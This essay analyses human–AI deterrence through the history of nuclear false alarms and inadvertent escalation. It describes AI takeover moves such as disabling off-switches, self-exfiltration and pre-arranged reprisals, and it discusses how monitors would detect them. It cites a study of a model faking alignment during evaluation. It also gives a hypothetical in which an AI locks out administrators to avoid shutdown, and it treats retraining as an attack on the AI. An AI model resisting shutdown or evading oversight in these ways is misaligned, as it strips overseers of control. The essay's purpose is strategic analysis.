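# False alarms and inadvertent escalation in human–AI deterrence

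## Deterrence between humans and AI, and the mistakes that could break it

Deterrence means keeping an opponent from acting by convincing it that acting would leave it worse off than holding back. The standard example is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each kept enough nuclear weapons on submarines and in hardened silos to devastate the other even after a surprise attack. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. The two governments did not have to trust each other, only to believe that an attack would bring retaliation they could not bear.

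*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build advanced AI, expresses the decision to launch a nuclear first strike as a threshold. Let π be the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can fire, V the value of winning that way, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the fixed loss from striking. An attack is worthwhile only if πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0, or equivalently V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If I is zero and D is 100, V must exceed 100 when the strike has a 50% chance of disarming the enemy, and 9,900 when it has a 1% chance.

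A government with a secure second strike can also wait and check when a warning comes in, because it knows its weapons will survive an attack. One that expects to lose its weapons in the first hour feels pressure to use them first. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study of escalation by the American research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, finds this "use-or-lose" pressure in new nuclear states, whose small arsenals might not survive an attack.

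RAND describes two means of deterrence besides retaliation: denial, which persuades the opponent that its attack would fail, and reassurance, which makes restraint worth the opponent's while. Reassurance matters because an opponent that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to behave. Credibility therefore requires the opponent to believe that it will be punished if it misbehaves and left alone if it does not.

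### What each side could threaten

In human–AI deterrence, humans and a capable AI would each refrain from attacking because each expects painful retaliation from the other. The worry begins with misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with those of the people responsible for it. But suspicion of misalignment is enough to start trouble, because people act on what they believe about a system.

The actions humans could take against an AI look much like ordinary software maintenance. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law-review article that models conflict between humans and AIs, Salib and Goldstein (2026) count as a human "attack" anything that keeps a misaligned AI from pursuing its goals, whether by shutdown, retraining or total control. Deletion is a permanent shutdown. Retraining counts as an attack because an AI whose goals are overwritten will no longer pursue the old ones, which, judged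 by those old goals, is as bad as deletion. Under current law, the company that owns an AI may do any of these things at will, and Salib and Goldstein expect governments to side with the company if the AI resists.

The AI would threaten sabotage and seizure of control. It might disable its off-switch, copy itself to servers that its owner does not control, or attack computer networks that people depend on. Salib and Goldstein add drones and chemical or biological weapons. To deter humans, the AI must be able to do some of this after they have moved against it, but it can do nothing once it is switched off. Its nearest equivalent to a missile submarine is a copy running out of their reach, or damage arranged in advance. A human monitor watching for a takeover would look for either preparation. International-relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which what one side does to protect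 itself makes the other less safe.

*Lessons from the Cold War*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a deterrent that would not require anyone to retaliate. If data centres need human workers to keep running, an AI that destroyed humanity would destroy itself too. A false alarm can't set it off, because it has no trigger. But it protects people only against extermination, since an AI that seized control and kept the technicians at work would lose nothing.

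### An AI strong enough to resist and weak enough to hurt

This account of deterrence assumes that the AI is moderately powerful. Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems into three tiers of power. Humans can reliably control a low-power system, however much its goals differ from theirs, so it cannot threaten them. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity, which leaves humans with no way to deter it. Deterrence applies to the moderate tier, which they place at roughly human-level capability, with wide margins on both sides. An AI in this tier has some chance of escaping human control but could lose everything if it tried.

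It is unclear how long AI would stay in that tier. Salib and Goldstein think it could be a long time, since humans may remain useful trading partners even to systems that outperform them. A skeptical commenter on Goldstein's LessWrong post *Will AI and humanity go to war?* remarked that negotiation with humans would be a small part of the survival problem for ants. Some formal work leaves out the middle tier. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) assumes for simplicity that any AI that attempts a takeover succeeds. Such an AI may still suffer losses in the fight, but a threat to shut it down afterwards could not deter it, and the prospect of being shut down beforehand only gives it a reason to act sooner.

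No standoff of this kind exists today. Salib and Goldstein place current systems in the low-power tier because their owners can turn them off. According to Computer Weekly, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 similarly found that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, and that there was too little evidence to tell when they might. But capabilities are developing unevenly. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from public release because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Skill at breaking into computers is one part of moderate power, but far from all of it.

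Human–AI deterrence shares much of its vocabulary with deterrence between states over AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter one another from bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects concerned. The parties to that regime are governments fighting over AI, whereas in human–AI deterrence the AI is itself a party that has to read warnings and decide whether to act on them, and it can misread them.

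### Three errors, and how two of them feed each other

A shutdown threat needs a trigger, a rule for what evidence sets it off, and so does an AI's plan to retaliate. Any trigger can produce false alarms, which are warnings of an attack or takeover when none is under way, and missed warnings, which are real attempts that raise no alarm or whose alarms people ignore. A more sensitive trigger, meaning one that needs less evidence, catches more real threats but also raises more false alarms.

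When humans disable an AI because of a false alarm, they lose whatever work it was doing, which is trivial for a homework assistant but serious for a system that balances a power grid. They also lose credibility. Salib and Goldstein argue that a misaligned AI already expects its owner to switch it off, so threatening it with further punishment achieves little. Each needless shutdown would give well-behaved AIs reason to expect to be switched off too. The company gets the benefit of a shutdown, while the danger of retaliation falls mostly on everyone else, so the company has less reason than the public would like to check an alarm before acting on it.

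An AI can make the corresponding mistake by launching a preemptive strike (an attack made in the belief that the other side is about to attack) when nobody had planned to shut it down. A missed warning may be the most harmful of the three errors, because people who have lost control of an AI may get no chance to correct their mistake. That is the main argument for a sensitive trigger, but the main argument against one is that a needless shutdown and an imagined threat can each make the other more likely.

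For example, suppose an AI schedules freight for a country's ports and railways. One night a contractor starts a backup that sends several terabytes to an outside data centre, and a security monitor flags the transfer as the AI copying itself out. The duty manager doubts this but cuts the AI off from half its servers as a precaution and calls in the engineers who hold the shutdown keys. The AI has no information about the backup and detects only that it is losing access without explanation and that the only people who can delete it are logging in at three in the morning. It locks the administrators' accounts, intending to unlock them once somebody explains. The manager, who thought an attack unlikely an hour earlier, now has apparent proof of one and orders the shutdown. The order looks to the AI like proof of an attack too, and could trigger any reprisal it has prepared.

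### Accident, false alarm, misread intention, inadvertent escalation

Ordinary speech would call everything that went wrong that night a mistake. The differences matter, because the remedies differ.

An accident is an event that nobody intended. RAND gives the example of 24 August 1940, when a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. In human–AI deterrence, the equivalent would be a technician deleting the wrong model. Training, careful procedures and well-designed equipment make accidents rarer but do not eliminate them. The freight story contains no accident, because the contractor meant to run the backup and the monitor worked as its designers intended.

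The monitor produced a false alarm, and people deliberately acted on the wrong information. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, observes that a nuclear launch in response to a false warning would blur the line between intended and unintended war for this reason. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged such a warning false and kept it from going further. Johnson also describes "catalytic" escalation, in which a third party provokes the clash, for instance by hacking one rival's systems and making the other appear responsible. Someone who wanted an AI shut down, or wanted it to attack, could forge evidence in the same way.

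A misread intention is a different kind of mistake. The manager correctly saw that the AI had locked the accounts but was wrong about why. Better sensors would not have helped, but it might have helped if the AI could explain itself and the manager had some reason to believe the explanation.

The whole night is an example of inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more severe through steps that neither side meant to have that effect. The term is associated with the political scientist Barry Posen, whose *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992) argues that a conventional war could create pressure to use nuclear weapons even without an accident or anyone preferring nuclear war. In his best-known scenario, which RAND summarises, NATO destroys Soviet air-defence radars and missile submarines during conventional fighting. Losing both its early warning and its means of retaliation, Moscow might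 conclude that a nuclear first strike was coming. According to Johnson, Posen attributed inadvertent escalation to the security dilemma, the confusion of war, and military doctrines that favour the offensive.

RAND's historical example is Korea in 1950. As United Nations forces advanced north towards the Chinese border, American leaders dismissed the possibility that China would intervene, but it did. Historians long thought the forces had provoked China by approaching the Yalu River, on the border. Later work in Chinese records suggests that the trigger was crossing the 38th parallel, far to the south. Chinese leaders had tried to signal their intention and did not realise that American leaders had missed the signal.

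An AI could hold thresholds that are just as hard to see. A company regards retraining a model before a product launch as routine, but if the model treats any change to its goals as an attack, the engineers have crossed a threshold they did not know existed. For such cases, RAND advises informing the opponent before trying to frighten it, because a threat cannot stop someone from taking a step whose significance they have not noticed. In the same study, RAND warns that the remedies can conflict, since measures that deter a deliberate attack may raise the risk of accidents, and gestures that calm a nervous opponent may encourage a calculating one. A shutdown system that activates at the slightest warning is an example of the first problem, and a promise never to act on ambiguous evidence is an example of the second.

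### Why the two sides would find each other hard to read

The governments in these examples were run by humans, who knew roughly what other humans want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the 2025 article that the LessWrong post introduces, Goldstein argues that humans and AIs would misjudge each other more often than states do. Goldstein focuses mainly on disagreement over who would win a fight, which makes a peaceful settlement harder to reach. Several of Goldstein's reasons apply just as well to judging whether the other side is about to attack.

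AI capabilities are hard to measure. Researchers test AI systems on benchmarks, often sets of multiple-choice questions, but there is no formula for converting a score into a chance of winning a war. Counting missiles was crude, but it measured something that mattered in a war. An AI's strengths and weaknesses would also be unlike a human opponent's. Nerve gas wouldn't harm it, for example, and the fighting might be over data and networks, where there are few precedents. This uncertainty gives each side more room to bluff, and Goldstein adds that people who have only known AI as an obedient tool may assume they would win.

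An AI's reasoning is also opaque. Its strategies come from training rather than from instructions written by engineers, and a system that behaves predictably in tests may do something unexpected in a new setting. Humans can copy the AI and watch how it behaves in staged crises, an advantage no nuclear power had over a rival. This advantage shrinks if the AI can tell that it is being tested. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of its model Claude, and the model reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed its evaluations. Goldstein also expects humans and AIs to analyse evidence differently, so they might make different forecasts even with full access to the same data.

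The difference in speed between AI systems and people could also cause mistakes. Goldstein suggests that AI systems may make decisions in nanoseconds, though that figure better fits a single processor operation. A language model takes seconds or longer to work through a problem, while a committee of officials needs hours. In the freight story, an explanation from the manager would probably have settled matters if it had arrived before the AI decided that it could not wait. An AI used to faster exchanges could mistake silence for a refusal to answer when people are still in a meeting.

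Finally, the two sides would have no history of conflict with each other. Human adversaries have often fought over the same ground before, with weapons that others have used many times, and they have a record of how the opponent behaved. Before a first human–AI conflict, neither side would have a record of how the other responds to a perceived threat, or how often its warnings turn out to be bluffs. The United States and the Soviet Union gained that knowledge over four decades, some of it from false alarms.

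## Nuclear false alarms and what stopped them

Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* counts four occasions since the late 1970s when American or Russian forces prepared for nuclear war because a warning system malfunctioned or mistook something harmless for an attack. They occurred in the United States in 1979 and 1980, the Soviet Union in 1983, and Russia in 1995. None led to a missile launch, and people still disagree about how close they came to nuclear war. The cases are relevant to human–AI deterrence because each side could devastate the other and relied on imperfect sensors. They are also a biased sample, because few people would have survived to document a false alarm that led to nuclear war.

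### How American officers checked a warning

Around 1980, a missile fired from the Soviet Union would have reached the United States in about 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the coast would have arrived sooner. The United States used two kinds of sensor to detect them. Satellites detected the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Because heat and radar echoes are different physical effects, something that fools one sensor will not usually fool the other. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes checking one sensor against the other as fundamental to the system's design.

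All the data went to NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD analysed it and passed the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and the Pentagon centre's backup in Maryland. These posts also received some satellite and radar data directly, so a duty officer at SAC could compare NORAD's account of a submarine attack with the sensor data SAC received directly.

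When something suspicious appeared, the four posts held a conference call at one of three levels. Duty officers handled a Missile Display Conference. A Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to help forces survive an attack. A Missile Attack Conference would have brought in the president, but by late 1980 nobody had called one.

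Alarms of the lowest grade were routine, because satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch also picked up other sources of heat. Hart and Goldwater count 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and another 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 the figures were 2,159 and 69. Only four alarms in those eighteen months reached the middle grade. In one, on 3 October 1979, a piece of rocket falling out of orbit looked on radar like a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, took a call about it at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he later wrote of wondering how to spend the four or five minutes that remained. In another, in March 1980, Soviet troops fired four missiles in training, and one seemed for a while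 to be heading for the United States.

### 9 November 1979: test data on a live system

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. A summary by the National Security Archive at George Washington University puts the number of missiles at 1,400.

NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation crossed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce exactly how this had happened. Newspapers reported that somebody at NORAD had loaded the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion.

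The Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him aboard. Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter, in a memorandum filed with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs and preparing to launch, and Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had the best access to the records, but he was also trying to reassure the president.

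The timing is uncertain too. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute and that the conference dismissed the attack in under six. According to the National Security Archive's summary, NORAD concluded, eight minutes after the warning, that an attack was under way. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters because a submarine's missiles might arrive within minutes.

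NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but radar and satellite data showed that the alarm was false. The radars that should have been tracking the missiles were working normally and detected nothing, and the satellites detected no launches. NORAD later spent $16 million on a separate test centre so that nobody would need to run simulations on the live system again.

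The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev learned of the alarm, perhaps from the American press, and sent Carter a secret complaint. He was most troubled by reports that nobody had told America's top leaders at the time. Hard-liners in Washington won the argument over how to reply, and the response called his complaint "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the wording gratuitously insulting and was disturbed by how complacent officials had become about false alerts. Although the Americans had contained the error themselves, it made the Soviets more nervous, and the American response did little to reassure them.

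### 3 and 6 June 1980: a failed component

At about 2:25 in the morning of 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first warning, the Pentagon's display began to show a different attack, first with 200 submarine-launched missiles and then with 220 land-based ones, all of which had supposedly already landed.

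NORAD constantly sent the other command posts filler messages to check that the lines were open, and the fault lay in these messages. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared them was replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screen took its data by a different route, so officers there saw nothing wrong, and they had no display of what they were sending to the other posts. This explanation may be incomplete. Pavel Podvig, who reconstructed the incident for the research website Russian Nuclear Forces (2023), points out that stray twos do not account for the 9,000 missiles that had appeared on the Maryland screen for a few seconds on 28 May. Brown also told Carter that engineers could not make the suspect chip fail again.

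SAC reacted within about two minutes, before anyone had called a conference. Its duty controller ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. SAC's commander-in-chief soon had them shut down the engines but stay aboard. By around 2:40, NORAD had told the others more than once that its sensors showed nothing, and every command post believed the data were false.

At 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference. Hart and Goldwater say this was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level also triggered survival measures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. By the senators' account, it did so after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. Podvig finds their explanation too generous and sees no good reason for even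 the lower-level conference. The officers had no checklist for a warning system they no longer trusted, so they kept following the one for an attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading, and SAC stood down a minute later.

NORAD then ran the same computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault, which recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles and the Pentagon's showed six. Engineers had installed a software check to catch a repeat, but it failed, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. Within about four minutes, NORAD declared that it had no confidence in the displays, but SAC stayed on alert for 17 minutes.

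Officers gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons why they had judged the data false on 3 June. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were being shown different attacks. Only the first reason depended on a satellite or radar. The second depended on knowing roughly what a Soviet attack should look like, and the third on being able to telephone colleagues who were looking at another screen.

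The senators concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, and thought it had been prudent to start the bombers' engines because planes on the ground would have had only minutes to escape. Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO), was more concerned. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) states that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis", and GAO officials later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements can both be true, because nobody came near a decision to launch, but people took the early steps quickly and almost automatically.

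The early steps could still matter, because the other side might see them. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who detected an American alert might respond with their own, which the Americans would then detect. According to the National Security Archive, an official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the same faults could have had worse results if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

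Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would cause officers to ignore a real one. In *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980), a memorandum to Carter, he called the situation very serious and promised to prevent this. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have coped with a real attack if the enemy had first fed stray data into the system. That fear is reasonable, but as Podvig observes, officers who train with it in mind will find it harder to dismiss data that make no sense.

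Several of the repairs were simple. NORAD got a display of its own outgoing messages, and the filler messages no longer looked like attack warnings. SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the crews at any indication of an attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors first. This check made an alert harder to trigger, but it would also cause a short delay if an attack were real.

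In the best-known story from these years, Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, recounts that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate, and was a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the episode in November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour better. In either case, Brzezinski held off only because he wanted to confirm the launch and the targets before waking Carter.

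### 26 September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. An alarm indicated that the United States had launched a missile. Four more reports followed.

The most likely cause was sunlight reflected off high clouds. Forden and colleagues worked out that the satellite on duty, the Malmstrom missile base in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line at that moment, so each cloud over the base could have reflected a flash that resembled a rocket's exhaust. The designers had tried hard to prevent this by having the satellites look across the edge of the Earth, where the atmosphere absorbs most reflected sunlight and a missile stands out against black space. They had also accepted that the sensors would miss the first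 minute or so of a missile's flight in return for fewer false alarms. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began to keep another satellite in a different position so that the same reflection would not affect both.

The alarm probably went up the chain of command automatically, since Petrov's later account suggests that the General Staff was calling to ask for more information. Petrov had little time to answer. The satellites were supposed to give about 30 minutes' warning and the ground radars about 15, so the radars might not have confirmed a real attack until half that time had passed.

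Petrov judged the alarm false and reported this to the higher command centre, mainly because a country starting a nuclear war would try to destroy as many of its opponent's missiles as it could at once, and five missiles were too few for that. According to Physics Today, Petrov also distrusted the new satellites, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. In Petrov's view, investigators later tried to scapegoat him to avoid admitting that the system had gone into service too early.

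Podvig, who co-wrote the 2000 article, praises what Petrov did but disputes the popular claim that Petrov saved the world (Russian Nuclear Forces, 2022). He argues that the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, whereas the popular story assumes that it was ready to launch as soon as its sensors reported an attack. In the 1980s it was moving towards launching while an attack was in progress, but under either plan it would have waited for nuclear explosions on its own territory. On a warning alone, the General Staff could do no more than issue a preliminary command that made the forces ready to retaliate. There were also at least three layers of command above Petrov's bunker: the command centres of the early-warning army and of the Air Defence Forces, and the General Staff. Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the error.

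The argument about Soviet launch policy is strong and makes the popular version much less dramatic, but the prediction about the higher command centres is weaker. Officers there would have had the same satellite data but known less about its faults, and if Petrov had endorsed the alarm, they would also have had an expert's confirmation. Forden and colleagues thought it was unclear who could order a launch at the time. Podvig concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm or stayed silent, and that Petrov did not know either.

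### 25 January 1995: a rocket to study the Northern Lights

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. Its speed and altitude matched those of a Trident, the missile carried by American submarines.

The rocket was a Black Brant XII, which NASA and Norwegian scientists had launched from the island of Andøya to study the Northern Lights. Scientists often fired rockets from there, but this one had four stages and happened to resemble a Trident missile. Forden and colleagues show that by the time the rocket came over the radar horizon, its burnt-out third stage was trailing behind it much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. It then shed its nosecone at about the same height and speed as a Trident does. Scientific American (1997) reports that Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks before, but the notice had not reached the right people.

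The single rocket in 1995 was worrying, even though it was flying away from Russia, because it could have been the preparation for a larger attack. It crossed the path that missiles from the main American fields would take towards Moscow, and a nuclear explosion high up at that point could have blinded Russia's radars to any missiles that followed. Petrov's reason for dismissing five missiles, that they were too few, therefore did not apply.

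Russia has never released the official details of the alarm, but President Boris Yeltsin took part directly in assessing it and deciding not to retaliate. The Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near its highest point, and then ended the alert. A real attack from submarines in the Atlantic might have left Moscow less than ten minutes from the first radar contact.

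Russia's satellites detected no launches from the American missile fields, and an attack meant to blind the radars made little sense if no missiles were following. This was only partly reassuring, because Russia had neither satellites nor radars that could detect Tridents fired from the Pacific. Some Western analysts regard the incident as a failure of Russian command, while Russian experts reply that the system worked under a grave threat. Forden and colleagues were more concerned about the next alarm. Most of the satellites that had reassured Yeltsin had failed by 2000, and the rest could monitor the American fields for at most 17 hours a day.

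### Able Archer 83: an exercise as the warning

Historians argue most about a case in which no sensor malfunctioned. From 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held an exercise, Able Archer 83, in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the scenario, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe led NATO to use chemical weapons, then to strike East European cities, and finally to launch an all-out nuclear attack. To Moscow, the exercise might have looked like cover for a real attack. The Soviet Union had itself used exercises in 1968 to move troops into Czechoslovakia.

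Some Warsaw Pact forces raised their alert level. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then the chief intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed and advised against raising American readiness to match. The exercise finished on schedule. Perroots became increasingly convinced that war had been close, and in 1989, as he was about to retire, he sent a memorandum that led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to review the episode.

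The board's 1990 report concluded that American actions might have inadvertently put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger", and that important Soviet leaders had genuinely believed America was seeking a degree of superiority that might lead it to attack by surprise. When the report became public, the National Security Archive (2015) announced that it proved the war scare was real. The National Security Archive (2013) had already answered the objection that Able Archer was an annual routine by listing at least four features that earlier exercises lacked. But the board was careful about the exercise itself, saying that Soviet commanders "may have been seriously concerned" and admitting that the depth of their concern was hard to measure.

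In May 1984, however, American intelligence officers judged that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent war. Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* argues from East European archives that they were right. Miles finds that most of the evidence for a near miss comes from one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain and remembered seeing urgent telegrams from Moscow. The documents Gordievsky smuggled out do not connect Able Archer to any fear of attack. Soviet officials' memoirs do not mention the exercise, although several describe September 1983, when Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, as the most dangerous moment of the period.

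Miles's most useful evidence concerns Project RYaN, the Warsaw Pact's attempt to detect preparations for a surprise attack. The board believed that RYaN fed a cycle in which anxious leaders demanded reports and the reports made them more anxious. RYaN's planners wanted to use computers to combine hundreds of indicators, including full car parks at government buildings, blood drives, museums packing away their exhibits and the mass slaughter of livestock. But in October 1983 the head of KGB foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the fundamental decisions about RYaN had not yet been made, and the list of 292 indicators was not finalized until 1986. Miles concludes that RYaN was an unfinished research project and that nobody would have started a war on the basis of it.

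That argument refutes the idea that RYaN was an automatic alarm. It is weaker against the board's broader claim, because leaders can be frightened without a computer's help and the KGB's archives remain mostly closed. The evidence supports the view that the autumn was tense and some Soviet forces took precautions, but not that the Soviet Union decided to strike or even discussed doing so.

A company that keeps a shutdown threat in reserve will want to rehearse it, and a rehearsal would contain most of the signs an AI would look for in a real shutdown. NATO's Able Archer exercise posed a similar problem, and the White House kept several of its most senior figures out of the exercise so that Moscow could tell it was only practice. An AI would need an equally visible sign that the people with the authority to delete it were not taking part, and it would have to trust that the sign was not a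 trick.

### Would the same safeguards exist against an AI?

Independent sensors did the most to end these alarms. They worked because the Soviet Union could not change what an American satellite reported, and because a missile launch is hard to hide. An AI copying itself to an outside server would produce nothing as visible as a missile's exhaust. The evidence would be in access logs and network records, perhaps on machines the AI could alter. People could add instruments out of its reach, such as a separate meter on the cable leaving the data centre. The meter would show that a large transfer had happened, which everybody in the freight example already knew, but not who had ordered it or why.

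Establishing that nothing was wrong would be even harder. Forden and colleagues think the most important thing America's warning satellites have done is assure leaders that nobody has launched. The satellites can do this because together they cover almost all of the Earth's surface at once. No instrument monitors every computer that might be running a copy of an AI. The AI could be worse off than humans, since it may know about the people around it only through cameras and networks those people control. If they cut it off from these while they investigate, it loses its way of checking whether they mean it harm.

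Petrov's argument that the attack was too small to be real would be of little help in judging an alarm about an AI, and might mislead. It assumed that a rational attacker would have to destroy a large arsenal in one blow. An AI trying to escape would have good reason to start with something minor, like one copied file or one new password, so a small signal would not be reassuring. The 1995 alarm is the better guide, because a single rocket caused alarm over what might follow it. An AI judging whether humans were about to shut it down would have even more difficulty, because a shutdown may take only one command from one person, and the absence of any larger action might not reassure it.

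The officers who checked the numbers on 3 June 1980 also had a detailed idea of how an attack would unfold. People assessing a possible AI attack could gain similar knowledge if researchers studied how AI systems behave when they try to evade control, and so learned which patterns make no sense as an attack. This would require observing many attempts, and a capable AI might avoid the known patterns.

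Political context also helped. A surprise attack outside a crisis seemed unlikely, so people doubted warnings that came in quiet times. In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and later Soviet leader, told the head of East Germany's secret police that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, because they were not building factories and palaces in order to destroy them. This guess about motives relied on Americans wanting things that Soviet leaders could recognise. People have much less basis for such a guess about an AI whose goals they suspect are not the ones they meant to give it. An AI might have a better basis for guessing about people. If they depend on its work, it can reason that they have something to lose by deleting it.

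Context can also make a false alarm more believable. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that NORAD gave strategic intelligence the same weight as satellites and radars, and that any two of the three could justify high confidence in an attack. In a tense period, intelligence could supply one of the two, so a single faulty sensor would have been enough to justify that confidence. An AI company would be in a similar position if it had just found signs of deception while testing a model and then received a false alarm from its network monitor.

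Every alarm left some time to respond. The alarms lasted between a few minutes and half an hour, roughly the flight time of a missile, which was a physical limit both sides knew. No comparable limit applies to an AI. Stealing a large model's files over an ordinary connection could take hours, while locking out administrators could take less than a second. The Soviet Union's plan to wait for actual explosions would have given it more time, with terrible consequences, but the plan depended on a secure second strike. People who expect to lose control of their off-switch in the first minute have no secure way to strike back.

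People can pause an AI opponent and restart it later, an option that no nuclear power had. SAC could similarly reverse the step of starting its bombers' engines, which Podvig allows was arguably not escalatory in itself. A pause that keeps the AI's files intact would make a false alarm much less harmful for everyone, provided that the AI expects people to restart it. If it doesn't, it will treat the pause as a deletion, which is the attack it feared.

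Reluctance to start a nuclear war is the hardest safeguard to assess, because it leaves little trace in the documents. It may have mattered less than people assume. Brzezinski was ready to retaliate, and SAC's crews started their engines on 6 June although everyone knew that the system was faulty. Still, anyone who could have ordered a launch knew that being wrong meant killing millions of people for nothing. Somebody deciding whether to switch off an AI would hesitate mostly for commercial reasons instead, especially where the AI earns a lot of money. That hesitation could as easily delay a necessary shutdown as prevent a needless one. An AI's own reluctance to strike would depend on its training, and engineers cannot yet measure that reluctance with any confidence.

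The nuclear systems also spread the decision over many people. Duty officers in four places had to believe a false alarm, or it had to pass through three command centres above Petrov, before it reached anyone who could take irreversible action. A company could copy this by requiring several people with different information to agree to a deletion. It is less clear how to divide the decision inside the AI, where the same system may read the warning, judge whether it is real and choose the response. Running several copies of the same model would not help much, because they are likely to make the same mistake.

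## Estimating the odds that an alarm is real

The officers who dismissed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 had minutes to decide and did no calculations. Analysts have since used the record of such alarms to estimate how often one will end in war. Estimating the odds that a single alarm is real takes simpler arithmetic, which is the same for alarms about AIs and missiles. But it requires knowing how common real attacks are, and nobody knows how common AI takeover attempts are.

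### From near misses to a yearly risk

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a fault tree to estimate the chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alarm. Engineers use these diagrams for nuclear reactors, to break a disaster down into the failures that must combine to cause it. Here, a false alarm must occur, officers must pass it up to the national leader, and the leader must decide to fire. The alarm could be of a familiar kind or come from a terrorist's nuclear bomb that looks like a missile strike. During a crisis, it could also be a low-level alarm that nobody has explained in time.

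The model treats false alarms as a Poisson process, in which events occur at random with a constant average rate. If alarms of type i arrive xᵢ times a year on average, and each has a chance pᵢ of getting past every safeguard, the yearly rate of mistaken launches is x = x₁p₁ + x₂p₂ + …. The chance of at least one mistaken launch in a year is 1 − e^(−x).

Barrett and colleagues took their alarm rates from NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983, when there were between 43 and 255 low-level alarms a year and either zero or two mid-level ones. They assumed that a crisis like the 1962 Cuban crisis most likely happens once in 50 years and lasts between 13 and 30 days. If officers need y minutes on average to explain an alarm and have w minutes before a decision is due, the chance that it is still unexplained by then is e^(−w/y). With the model's most likely values for the United States in a crisis, that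 chance is about 0.3% for missiles from Russian soil, which leave 20 minutes, and 40% for missiles from a submarine, which leave just over three.

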